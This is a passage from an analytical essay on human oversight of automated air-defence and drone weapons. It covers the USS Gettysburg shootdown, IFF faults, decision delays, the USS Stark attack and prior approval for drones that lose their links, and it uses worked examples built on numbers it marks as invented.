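The reduced radar coverage came from a restriction rather than a breakdown, but it had a similar effect on the evidence. The Link 16 outage is easy to overrate because the link had come back more than two hours before the shots. Its return may even have done harm if it encouraged people to trust a link that still did not show every friendly aircraft. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but this is hard to reconcile with the IFF and radar malfunctions it lists in the same article, or with the passages of the investigation that TWZ quotes.

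The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. They found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping concerns to themselves and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions none of the equipment faults. It lists too little training together, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up insistently when a colleague seems to be making a mistake.

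The equipment faults and human errors are harder to separate than this summary suggests. Multiple crew members knew that the IFF system failed frequently, and Business Insider reports that the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's ability to share tracks and identities with others early in the deployment. But the ship did not report the failures properly, and the strike group did little about them. The watch that took over during the jets' return did not know about the failures because the people who did had not passed the information on.

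The harshest finding is that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". If so, this was a failure of willingness or attention, like that of Skitka's students, who followed wrong instructions with the correct gauges in front of them. But the finding covers the whole strike group, and the person making the decision may not have had all the information that others had. Some people on the carrier presumably knew that jets were still coming in to land, while people on the cruiser thought that all the jets had landed.

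An outsider can't easily judge how much of this information the captain had. The investigators say that "multiple data points" indicated friendly aircraft, but their report was the most heavily redacted of the four the Navy released that day. They also knew what the tracks were when they wrote it. They say that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's accumulated risk.

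Hodges left the ship about a month after the shootdown, at what the Washington Times describes as the end of a standard two-year tour. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the naval-history site Station HYPO, argues that because the Navy did not relieve him for cause, responsibility must extend far beyond his ship. That may be true, but his departure is weak evidence for it because the Navy has kept its disciplinary decisions secret. The equipment problems are better evidence that others share the blame. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

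Aegis, the ship's combat system, is automated but is not a learned AI model. The accident also differs from the Patriot shootdowns in what the screens showed. Patriot's software had labelled friendly aircraft as missiles, whereas the Gettysburg's screens showed the two Super Hornets as "unknown", and the team concluded that they were missiles. "Unknown" was a fair label given what the ship was receiving, but the team found it suspicious because they thought a friendly jet would have shown up as friendly.

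### What a silent aircraft tells the operator

That way of thinking has a long history. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) says that the burden of proof had for years rested with the aircraft, and that an aircraft that failed to prove itself friendly would "almost certainly" be labelled hostile and fired on. This rule is sensible when the equipment works, but an invented example shows how quickly that changes when the equipment fails.

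Suppose that, before sending an IFF query, an operator puts the odds that a track is hostile at 1 to 4, or 20%. Friendly aircraft answer 98% of the time, and hostile ones never do. If the aircraft doesn't answer, the odds change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a hostile aircraft is silent / chance that a friendly one is silent)

With working equipment, this gives 1/4 × 1/0.02, or 12.5 to 1, which is about a 93% chance that the aircraft is hostile. If a fault on the ship means that only 40% of friendly aircraft seem to answer, the odds fall to 1/4 × 1/0.6, or about 0.42 to 1, which is a 29% chance.

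| | IFF working | IFF faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft, all silent | 100 | 100 |
| Friendly aircraft that seem silent, out of 400 | 8 | 240 |
| Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile | 93% | 29% |

An operator who doesn't know about the fault will still believe 93%, which was right last week. Their reasoning is sound, and may be very careful, but it relies on an outdated figure.

In signal detection terms, the fault lowers d′, and because it is silent, the operator also keeps a criterion that suited the better evidence.

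Knowing the true figure would not always change the decision to fire. If shooting down a jet would kill its crew of two and a missile might kill 20 sailors, the threshold for firing under the rule from the Patriot cases is about 9%. Both 93% and 29% are well above that, so a captain who truly had to choose at once might fire either way.

Checking before firing is more valuable when IFF is faulty. If the captain of a ship with working IFF called the carrier about every silent aircraft, the calls would save 8 friendly aircraft out of 108 silent ones. With the faulty IFF, they would save 240 out of 340. When 93% of silent aircraft are hostile, a captain may reasonably think a call would waste precious seconds, but when only 29% are hostile, more than two-thirds of calls would identify a friendly aircraft. The investigators' claim that there was time to prevent the shootdown is important because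 an unnoticed failure does the most harm when there is time to check but nobody thinks it worthwhile.

The error grows when two sources fail together, because the operator counts each failure as separate evidence that the aircraft is hostile. Suppose a friendly aircraft's own reports over Link 16 also normally reach the screen 98% of the time, independently of IFF. An aircraft missing from both would then seem 99.8% likely to be hostile. If both sources have fallen to 40% without the operator knowing, the actual probability is about 41%.

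Telling the operator about the fault might still not be enough. On the Gettysburg, people believed the friendly aircraft had all landed, so anything still in the air would have looked dangerous before anyone queried it. Suppose this belief raises the starting odds that an aircraft is hostile to 9 to 1. Even an operator who knows that only 40% of friends answer will conclude that a silent aircraft is 94% likely to be hostile. The misunderstanding about the jets' return could have done as much damage as the broken IFF, and even a perfect maintenance report would not have corrected it.

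A crew can sometimes find a silent fault by watching aircraft it already knows to be friendly. Suppose the crew initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the IFF system is faulty in the way described. If one known friend fails to answer, the chance of a fault rises to about 23%, and if a second also fails, it rises to about 90%. These figures assume that the replies fail independently, and the method requires someone to keep count. It also requires known friends to watch, so a crew that believes they have all landed can't use it.

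An operator who allows even a 10% chance that the IFF has this fault should lower their estimate that a silent aircraft is hostile from 93% to 76%. The members of the Gettysburg's crew who had watched the IFF fail over the previous weeks should have put the chance of this fault well above 10%.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

If a silent fault misleads operators by leaving them with an outdated figure, the obvious remedy is to give them the current one. Psychologists have tested this on a device very similar to IFF. An interrogator on a soldier's rifle signals transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets, and the aid reports "unknown" if none replies.

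Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people identify targets in a simulation, with and without an automated aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the experimenters told half the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how far the aid shifted each person's response bias, which is closely related to the criterion. Participants who were told the aid's reliability matched their bias to it more closely than those who had to work it out from experience.

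This is encouraging, because a silent fault leaves operators with an outdated criterion. But a simulation with 24 people is a small basis for a military procedure, and the experimenters knew exactly how reliable the aid was because they had set its reliability. Participants' trust in the aid correlated with both how reliable they believed it was and how much they relied on it. Oddly, those beliefs did not correlate with reliance, so people who know how reliable an aid is may still not act on that knowledge.

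A spoken warning also goes out of date, so Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, tested displays that showed both a target's identity and the aid's current reliability. They showed reliability as either a pie chart or a random mesh, a patchwork whose mix of colours represented the reliability, and either combined it with the identity or kept the two separate. In the first experiment, participants engaging targets in a simulated battle relied on the aid more appropriately when the two were combined. They also told targets apart better with the mesh than with the pie chart.

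The second experiment used brief views of still scenes from the simulation, and the advantage in telling targets apart appeared only at the lower levels of reliability. Those levels are the more useful ones to study for a ship with failing sensors, but the result depends on the task and the reliability level, so it is not yet a design rule. Someone watching dozens of tracks also has less attention for each one than a person aiming a rifle.

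An overall reliability figure is also weak because it averages good and bad conditions. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, point out that many failures of real automation are systematic, and they designed an experiment with 60 command-and-control teams to study the problem. An IFF system that works perfectly for nine days and not at all on the tenth is 90% reliable overall, but that figure understates its reliability on the first nine days and greatly overstates it on the tenth.

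The best test of a changing confidence figure comes from aviation. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall but call for nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a decision aid for icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw a continually updated confidence rating for the aid's performance.

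The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it did not work. The result is more persuasive than most in this field because the pilots were experienced and the task was close to their real job. But part of the benefit came from having a second chance, which operators rarely get in air defence. A pilot who feels that the aircraft is not recovering can try the opposite response, whereas an operator who has launched a missile may have less than a minute to discover the mistake and may have no way to undo it.

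Precise information seems to help more than the general descriptions that Horowitz and Kahn's participants and Skitka's students received, which didn't indicate when a mistake was likely. The pilots with the updated display had some idea of when to expect one, so they could reserve their doubts for those cases.

People may believe an aid's stated confidence when they shouldn't. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people a target-detection task with an imperfect aid. They presented the aid as an expert or a novice, with a stated confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%. People were more willing to comply when the aid was presented as an expert and its stated confidence was high. That is reasonable if the confidence is accurate, but an aid with an undetected fault may go on reporting 75%, and people will be more willing to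 follow it if they think it is an expert.

Constant updates also compete with the tracks for attention. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) instead proposes software that prompts people to reconsider only when it infers from their behaviour that they trust a system too much or too little. In related tests by the same researchers, people who received such prompts adjusted their trust better than people who received none. On a crowded display, an occasional prompt might be easier to notice than a number that is always there. But to recognise excessive trust, the software needs a good estimate of how well the system is working, which is hard to get when a failure is silent.

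Every experiment on disclosed reliability has the same difficulty, because the experimenters controlled the aid and could supply an accurate reliability figure. Nobody on the Gettysburg's watch could do that. An aid that computes its confidence from incoming data will easily detect some failures, such as a datalink that has stopped delivering messages, but it may miss others completely. For example, the misaligned Iranian radar could have measured every aircraft consistently, and a confidence figure based on those measurements could have been high. Learned models add further errors in confidence.

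A single percentage also hides the difference between conflicting evidence and no evidence. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that identification software must convey "uncertainty, ambiguity, and ignorance" to its users. The transferable belief model allows software to leave part of its belief uncommitted. If two good sensors give equally strong but conflicting reports on one track, and no sensor has reported anything useful about another, ordinary probability might show both tracks as 50% hostile. A belief model can show the first as half hostile and half friendly, and the second as entirely undecided.

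When a jet seems silent because the ship's IFF is faulty, "undecided" would be a far better display than "probably hostile" because it prompts the operator to look for evidence elsewhere. The software can show "undecided" only if an automatic test has detected the fault or a sailor has reported it.

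## How much delay can checking survive?

Looking for more evidence takes time, and if the link is slow, an incoming missile may hit before the evidence arrives. Researchers have studied delay since the 1960s, but mostly in people who steer a machine remotely. Delay affects people who supervise a machine differently.

### Steering a machine and supervising one

Someone steering a machine has to see the result of one movement before making the next. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) had people handle objects with a remote-controlled arm while he delayed the signals between the controls and the arm. Without being told to, most of them made a movement, waited to see the result, and then moved again. They did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take under delay from measurements made without delay.

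In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) repeated Ferrell's test, replacing the very simple arm with one that copied the movements of the operator's own arm and hand. The picture arrived 3.5 seconds late. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. Their times again rose with the number of times they stopped to wait, and the delay hurt performance most where the work needed the greatest precision. On this pattern, a job that takes 10 seconds without delay and needs six pauses would take about 31 seconds with Black's delay.

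Sheridan's supervisory control avoids most of this waiting because a supervisor exchanges far fewer messages with the machine. Approving a recommendation takes one message, and asking another unit about a track takes two, including the answer. An air-defence operator can therefore tolerate a delay that would make steering painfully slow, provided that the check needs only one or two exchanges. But a missile keeps moving while the operator waits, unlike Black's blocks.

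Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, tested a form of control between steering and supervising. Each of 21 people directed a swarm of 40 simulated robots searching for 40 targets. They could stop the swarm, give it a heading or make it stay together, and the robots coordinated the details among themselves. In the delayed conditions, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots, and the picture of the swarm took another 10 seconds to come back. One of these conditions added a display predicting where each robot would be.

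| | No delay | 10 seconds each way | Same delay, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |

The delay reduced people's target scores by about 16%, and the prediction recovered roughly two-thirds of that loss. Walker and colleagues conclude that the prediction removed the delay's effect, because scores with it did not differ significantly from scores without delay. But with only 21 people, the test could easily have missed a real difference of one target.

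The prediction was also unusually easy because the robots moved at a constant speed and the software had the operator's commands. A hostile aircraft can turn at any time, and its predicted position then shows where it would have been if it had kept going straight.

People gave fewer commands under delay because they waited to see what the last one had done. This waiting partly helped the swarm, because each new heading disturbed the robots and they kept together better when left alone, but it has no such benefit in air defence.

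None of these experiments tested whether people can recognise a wrong recommendation. Ferrell and Black measured manual control. The people in Walker's experiment had to judge where to search and when to intervene, but no aid gave them recommendations. Their relevance to air defence is mostly about waiting time. Every exchange takes a full round trip, and an operator who acts sooner does so without the answer.

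### A missile 30 kilometres away

Suppose a radar detects a missile 30 km away, closing at 300 metres per second. The defenders must hit it at least 6 km away, a distance it reaches after 80 seconds. Their interceptor averages 900 metres per second and needs nearly 7 seconds to fly 6 km, so they have about 73 seconds after detection to complete any check and launch.

Fixed steps, such as forming the track and preparing the launcher, take 25 seconds. The operator needs 15 seconds to assess the track, and another unit needs 20 seconds to answer a query about it. Suppose that the question, the answer and the launch command all travel over links with the same one-way delay, *d*. Then, in seconds:

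time available = 73 − 25 − *d*

time needed = 15 + 20 + 2*d*

| One-way delay | Time available | Needed to assess and query | Needed to assess only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 47 | 37 | 15 |
| 4 seconds | 44 | 43 | 15 |
| 10 seconds | 38 | 55 | 15 |
| 30 seconds | 18 | 95 | 15 |

Once the delay passes a little over 4 seconds, the operator no longer has time to query for outside evidence, but can still look at the aid's own display and approve in time until the delay reaches about 33 seconds. Between those limits, approvals arrive on time and the log shows a human decision every time, but the operator can't get the outside evidence that might expose an error. A commander who tests only whether approvals arrive on time will accept delays more than seven times the longest that allows checking.

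The operator can also save time by sending the query at once and assessing the track while waiting. The check then takes 20 + 2*d* seconds and fits with delays up to about 9 seconds. With a 10-second delay it still runs over, but only by 2 seconds.

Losing radar range can be worse than a slow link. With no delay, the original check leaves about 13 seconds to spare. The missile flies 4 km in that time, so if jamming cuts the radar's range from 30 km to 25 km, there is no longer enough time for the check, even if messages arrive instantly.

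The check also doesn't fit if the defenders want time for a second interceptor. If they need 10 seconds to see that the first has missed and launch another, they must launch the first within about 51 seconds of detection, which leaves 26 seconds for a check that takes 35. So a crew may have to choose between checking the target and having a second chance to hit it.

The delay *d* also won't be constant on a real link. When jamming makes it vary, an operator who can't tell whether an answer will take 22 seconds or 60 doesn't know whether asking is worth the wait.

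### The case for automatic fire

If the operator can't check in time, there seems little point in waiting for approval. The Cipher Brief article argues that rubber-stamp review slows the system without making it safer. In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, Igor Cherepinsky, who ran an automated-helicopter project at Sikorsky, similarly complains that when designers don't know how to automate something, they hand control back to a person who may have "zero chance of success".

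Some systems are designed to act without a human when the human may be too slow. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a mode of the Aegis system in which the ship defends itself without its operator, because the operator may not finish the necessary actions in time. Another mode automates everything except pressing the fire button. Inagaki also describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground and takes over if the pilot doesn't respond. Letting a system take over the controls is an easier decision than letting it fire, because an unnecessary climb usually harms nobody.

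The attack on the frigate USS Stark illustrates the danger of waiting. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the ship with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of its crew. The Stark never fired a weapon. The Navy's formal investigation, which the Department of the Navy (2018) released with many passages blacked out, gives the approximate sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
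|---|---|
| 21:03 | An operator asks to warn the aircraft by radio, and the officer running the watch says, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The aircraft turns towards the ship, 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody in the combat information centre notices |
| 21:07 | It launches the first missile; a lookout sees a light and takes it for something on the surface; the officer notices the turn and orders a warning |
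| 21:08 | It launches the second missile while the ship is sending radio warnings |
| 21:09 | The missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The communications links were all working. An American radar plane had been following the Mirage for about an hour, and another US ship had repeatedly reported that the jet was flying an attack profile. But the watch assumed it would fly past, as Iraqi aircraft regularly did. When the attack began, the weapons control post was empty and another operator had left to use the toilet.

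The ship had a gun system, Phalanx, that could detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. The investigators found that it was in stand-by throughout. The captain, Glenn Brindel, said he kept it in manual so that it wouldn't fire on friendly aircraft or ships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. Industry sources in the same article questioned this reasoning, because the crew could have set the system to look only for objects moving as fast as a rocket.

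It is uncertain whether automatic mode would have saved the ship. Navy investigators concluded that the combat system, properly used, could have defended the Stark without the ship taking the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. A congressional committee, quoted in Time, thought the crew could have reduced the chance of a hit but not ruled it out. According to a 1988 analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if it had been on automatic and the ship had turned side-on. Instead, the missiles came in near the edge of the gun's blind zone. The crew also hadn't fired the gun for training in almost two months, and it had intermittently failed a routine test. Brindel later blamed the ship's radars and electronics, but the official findings contradict him.

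The case for firing without a human check is strongest for weapons like Phalanx, which fires at fast objects within about a mile of the ship. Few friendly aircraft fly straight at a warship at that range, so a well-set gun could have a very low error rate. The case is weaker for long-range missiles. The Stark had an audible alarm for incoming missiles, but the operator had switched off the sound because, he said, false alarms set it off too easily. If the same signal had launched missiles automatically, those false alarms would have endangered other ships and aircraft in the Gulf. Less than fourteen months after the Stark was hit, the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger airliner, in the same waters.

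### When review is worth the delay

Inagaki argues that general principles can't settle whether a person should always have the final say, and that designers need to compare the options quantitatively. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) had proposed a way to do this in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. Their method weights the harm from each kind of mistake by how often the person or the machine makes it, then selects the option with the better expected result. The comparison needs to include how common real threats are, because a tendency to raise false alarms matters more when real threats are rare.

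For air defence, this means extending the earlier test of whether human review reduces errors. The extended version weights each error by the lives it costs, and counts right shots that come too late as well as those the operator refuses. Review by consent then beats automatic fire if

*e* × *c* × *F* > (1 − *e*) × (*f* + *l*) × *M*

As before, *e* is the aid's error rate, *c* is the catch rate, and *f* is the share of right recommendations that the operator refuses. *F* is the number of deaths from shooting down a friendly aircraft, and *M* is the number from letting a missile through. The new term, *l*, is the share of right recommendations that the operator approves too late. The catch rate here includes wrong shots that were prevented only because the approval came too late.

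Suppose *F* is 100, *M* is 30, interceptors never miss, and 5 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. Degraded links give the operator less evidence, so the operator catches fewer errors. The operator also refuses more correct shots out of doubt and approves more of them too late.

| Per 100 recommendations | Good links | Degraded links |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shots stopped, out of 5 | 4 (80%) | 1 (20%) |
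| Right shots refused or too late, out of 95 | 1.9 (2%) | 9.5 (10%) |
| Deaths that review prevents | 400 | 100 |
| Deaths that review causes | 57 | 285 |

Review saves a net 343 lives when links are good but causes a net loss of 185 when they are degraded, even though the operator may be just as conscientious in both cases.

This comparison holds the aid's error rate at 5%, but the jamming that weakens the operator will often make the aid worse too. If 20 of the 100 recommendations are wrong, the degraded review prevents 400 deaths and causes 240, so it is again worth having. With these catch and refusal rates, review beats automatic fire once the aid is wrong more than about 13% of the time. A commander who switches to automatic fire because the links are bad may therefore do so just when the aid is least fit to be used without review.

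### Holding fire

Another option is not to fire at all, which loses (1 − *e*) × *M* lives per recommendation because every real missile gets through. In the example, when the aid is right 95% of the time, this is much worse than automatic fire, losing 2,850 lives per 100 recommendations instead of 500. But if jamming or a faulty sensor makes half of the recommendations wrong, holding fire loses 1,500 lives, compared with 4,150 for the degraded review and 5,000 for automatic fire.

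With the same invented numbers, the best choice depends on the aid's error rate as follows.

| | Automatic fire is best | Review is best | Holding fire is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good links | below 0.7% wrong | 0.7% to 60% | above 60% |
| Degraded links | below 13% wrong | 13% to 25% | above 25% |

As communications degrade, the range of aid error rates in which review is the best choice narrows from both ends. It disappears when review stops right shots at the same rate as wrong ones, which is a d′ of 0. The operator can then do no better than to fire at everything the aid recommends if the aid is wrong less than about 23% of the time, and at nothing otherwise.

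The figures depend heavily on the stakes. If a missile would kill 300 people instead of 30, then with degraded links, holding fire would become the best choice only when about 77% of recommendations were wrong. A crew in combat also doesn't know *e*, *c* or *l*, so commanders would have to estimate them roughly beforehand from tests with planted errors and deliberately slowed links.

A crew that holds fire can still shoot later, up to the launch deadline. Waiting until then sacrifices little except the chance to fire a second interceptor, and it may bring new evidence, as it probably would have for the crew that shot down the Tornado.

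The destroyer USS Coontz used such a wait to prepare its defenses. Three days before the attack on the Stark, an Iraqi Mirage also approached the Coontz, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's article. When the aircraft came within 39 miles, the Coontz asked it to identify itself. While waiting for an answer, the crew turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the launcher for chaff, a decoy that confuses a missile's radar. The aircraft never turned towards the ship. The preparations may not be the reason, since it may never have intended to attack, but they put nobody in danger and would have saved time if the ship had needed to fire.

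If the crew in the example does 20 of the 25 seconds of fixed steps while assessing the track and waiting for the reply, it has 58 seconds available with a 10-second delay. The full check needs 55 seconds, so the crew can once again complete it without a faster link.

The Cipher Brief article also recommends treating reversible actions differently from irreversible ones. A ship with poor links might release chaff automatically but wait for consent before launching a missile. The U.S. Naval Institute's article says chaff could have been effective for the Stark even if released very late. But decoys don't always work, so relying on one while holding fire means accepting some risk to the crew.

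Someone also has to switch between options as conditions change, and the crew may be too busy to do it. Inagaki cites an experiment in which workload could rise suddenly, and automation seemed to help more when the computer switched it on than when people had to do so themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reports that Brindel said the Stark's crew was still switching Phalanx to automatic when time ran out. A computer could switch instantly, for example whenever the link's delay passed 4 seconds. But then an enemy able to jam the link could choose when the ship no longer needed its operator's approval to fire.

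## Does approval given before the link is lost still count?

A warship's crew that loses its links still has its own radar and launchers, but the pilot of an attack drone may lose both the picture and the controls, because the same radio link carries them. Defenders tend to put jammers near the drone's target, so if the drone needed human approval in its last few seconds, jamming could stop the attack every time. Engineers have therefore moved the human decision earlier. The operator picks a target or an area while the link works, and the drone completes the attack after contact ends. This is *prior approval*, meaning authority given in advance for what the system will do after contact is lost.

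How much the operator decides in advance varies a lot. The Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives several examples. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a *loitering munition* (a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it), could keep chasing a target the operator had selected even if the data link failed. The operator gave up control only for the final dive. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and attack enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. The person who launches it approves a type of target and a search area, but not a particular radar. An operator can also approve something in between, such as a particular column of tanks, and leave the machine to find it.

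For the Switchblade, prior approval is similar to firing a guided missile, since only moments pass between when a person last sees the target and the impact. Approval has to cover more the longer a machine flies without human control and the more decisions are left to it.

The same drone can also operate under more than one kind of approval. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with the operator "on the loop", which is close to approval by exception. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each engagement, which is approval by consent. Approval by consent needs a working link just when an enemy will try hardest to jam it, so a commander who keeps losing drones this way will be tempted to change the setting.

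### What the drones in Ukraine and Russia really did

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopter drones. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. Each drone also carried AI that could adjust its flight path after it lost its radio signal, identify and rank targets with its camera, and detonate on impact.

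Nobody seriously disputes that the drones reached the airfields and hit aircraft, but what the AI did is much less certain. The article describes what the drones were equipped to do, but gives no count of how many, if any, lost contact and finished alone. Spiderweb was remote piloting with an unused backup if none did, but a large-scale use of prior approval if most did. It is also unclear whether people or software chose the particular aircraft, since people selected the groups but software could rank the targets.

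Parked aircraft are about the easiest case for prior approval. They don't move, they look much the same from one minute to the next, and few civilians are on a military airfield. A ten-minute-old approval would have been nearly as good as a fresh one.

Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and Just Security writes that it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where radio control is impossible. Ukraine can readily examine drones that crash on its territory, but as Russia's enemy it has reasons to describe Russian weapons as advanced and reckless. Even an honest examination of a computer and camera in the wreckage can show that a drone was able to finish an attack alone, but not necessarily what its operators had told it to look for or whether it had found the right target.

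An older dispute shows that this kind of uncertainty can last for years. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had attacked without an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a person is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions.

| Case | Better supported | Claimed or unclear |
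|---|---|---|
| Spiderweb, June 2025 | Ukrainian drones hit aircraft on Russian airfields, and people selected the target groups | Whether any drone lost contact and finished by itself; who chose each aircraft |
| V2U, from February 2025 | Russia deployed the weapon | That it selects and attacks targets with no operator; how often it has done so |
| Kargu-2, Libya | The drone was in use in the war | That it chose and attacked people or vehicles by itself |

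In all three cases, the evidence of what the machine could do is better than the evidence of what it did, partly because losing the link also cuts off the operator's view of the attack. Even the side that launched the drone may not know what it did.

### Ten tanks, twenty minutes later

Just Security poses a harder, hypothetical case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the drones now hunt them one at a time?

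Whether earlier approval still counts depends on what the commander approved. "Attack that tank formation" could mean those particular tanks wherever they go, the formation for as long as it stays together, or any enemy tank in the area. While the tanks are together, all three meanings lead to the same attack, so nobody has a reason to ask which one the commander intended.

If the commander meant those particular tanks, the approval still seems to count after they scatter, but the swarm has no good way to apply it. Each tank belonged to the approved group because of its position relative to the others. A drone that finds a lone tank under some trees may be able to confirm that it is the right model and near the right place, but it can't confirm that the tank was part of the formation unless something has tracked it the whole time. In practice, the swarm would be attacking any tank of that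 model in the area, which is much broader than what the commander approved.

How much broader depends on how far the tanks could have gone. Say there are ten of them, they can drive at 30 km/h in any direction, and every 10 square kilometres contains one other vehicle that the software would mistake for one of them. It might be a friendly tank or a large tractor. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this section's examples.)

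| Time since the last sighting | Area the tanks could be in | Lookalikes in that area | Chance that a vehicle the software picks is an approved tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 km² | 2 | 84% |
| 10 minutes | 79 km² | 8 | 56% |
| 20 minutes | 314 km² | 31 | 24% |

The area grows with the square of the time, so doubling the delay quadruples the number of lookalikes. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes the tanks left at once and the drones search the whole circle. If a reconnaissance drone had kept watching until two minutes before the swarm arrived, the tanks could be no more than 1 km from where it last saw them, and the chance would be about 97%. So a recent sighting matters more than a recent approval, provided that somebody can pass the sighting on to the swarm.

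Besides identifying the tanks, the commander presumably judged that they were a threat and that no civilians were close to them. If one tank has since driven into a farmyard where a family is sheltering, or its crew has climbed out to surrender, the approval is out of date even if the swarm identifies the tank correctly.

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, argues that talk of a human "in the loop" falsely implies continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons don't have. It says humans exercise judgment when they authorise force, before a weapon is deployed. That is right about artillery, whose crews can't call back a shell. But a shell aimed at the tanks goes to where the tanks were, and if they have left, it probably hits an empty field. The swarm follows them into the farmyard, or follows something that looks like them. A gunner approves fire on one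 place and can look at what is there first, whereas approval for a search covers everything that the machine might find and mistake for the target, most of which nobody has looked at.

Changes after the link fails can greatly lower the catch rate. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed targets are wrong and the operator refuses 4 of them, a catch rate of 80%. The operator approves the other 96, and then the link fails. If the situation changes so that a tenth of the 95 correct targets become wrong, there are another 9 or 10 wrong attacks that nobody can stop. The operator has now prevented only 4 of 14 or 15 wrong attacks, or about 28%, despite being just as careful.

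Prior approval can therefore be substantive oversight of the errors that were visible when the operator gave it, but not of later ones. For the scattered tanks, the most convincing answer is that approval lapsed once the swarm could no longer tell the approved tanks from other vehicles. It would have lapsed earlier if the tanks had moved in among civilians. Just Security is more cautious, saying it is uncertain whether the swarm may go on searching, but that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment. It adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then broke the law.

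The commander could have approved more at the start, for instance "these tanks, and any that leave the formation, within 2 km of the crossroads, until 14:20". That would be a real decision if the commander knew what else was within 2 km of the crossroads. Otherwise it would be a guess, even though the order was more detailed.

### Limits that a machine can check by itself

An order given before the link is lost sets limits on the target, the area and the time. After that, the machine has to apply those limits without help, using whatever equipment the enemy hasn't jammed.

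| Limit | What it prevents | What it misses | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Attacks on other kinds of object | Lookalikes, and real targets that have surrendered | Reliable recognition |
| Area | Following a target into a town | Civilians who enter the area | A correct position |
| Time | Acting on very old information | Changes that happen early | A clock |
| Circumstances | Attacks after a listed change, such as the formation breaking up | Changes that nobody listed | Sensors that can detect the change |

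A time limit is the crudest of these and the hardest to interfere with, because an onboard clock works without a radio link. An area limit fails if spoofed signals give the drone a false position. A limit on circumstances comes closest to what the commander cares about, but it relies most on the machine's judgment. For example, a drone programmed to stop if civilians are near the target has to be able to recognise them.

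The right time limit can be worked out roughly from the tank example. Let *n* be the number of approved targets, *v* their speed, *D* the number of lookalikes per square kilometre, and *p* the lowest acceptable chance that a vehicle the software picks is an approved one. The approval should then expire after

*t* = √[*n*(1 − *p*) / (π*pD*)] / *v*

For ten tanks moving at 30 km/h, with 0.1 lookalikes per square kilometre and a minimum of 80%, the formula gives a limit of a little under 6 minutes. In a desert with a hundredth as many lookalikes, the limit is about 56 minutes. There is no limit for a target that can't move, which is one reason the approvals in Spiderweb could stay valid for so long. For aircraft moving at 250 metres per second, the same calculation gives about 11 seconds.

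So a single expiry time for every weapon would make little sense. The formula also covers only mistaken identity, not the risk to bystanders. Even a fixed target such as a bridge can have a bus on it when the drone arrives.

### Abort, return or continue

A drone also needs instructions for what to do when the link fails. It can abort the attack, fly home, or continue.

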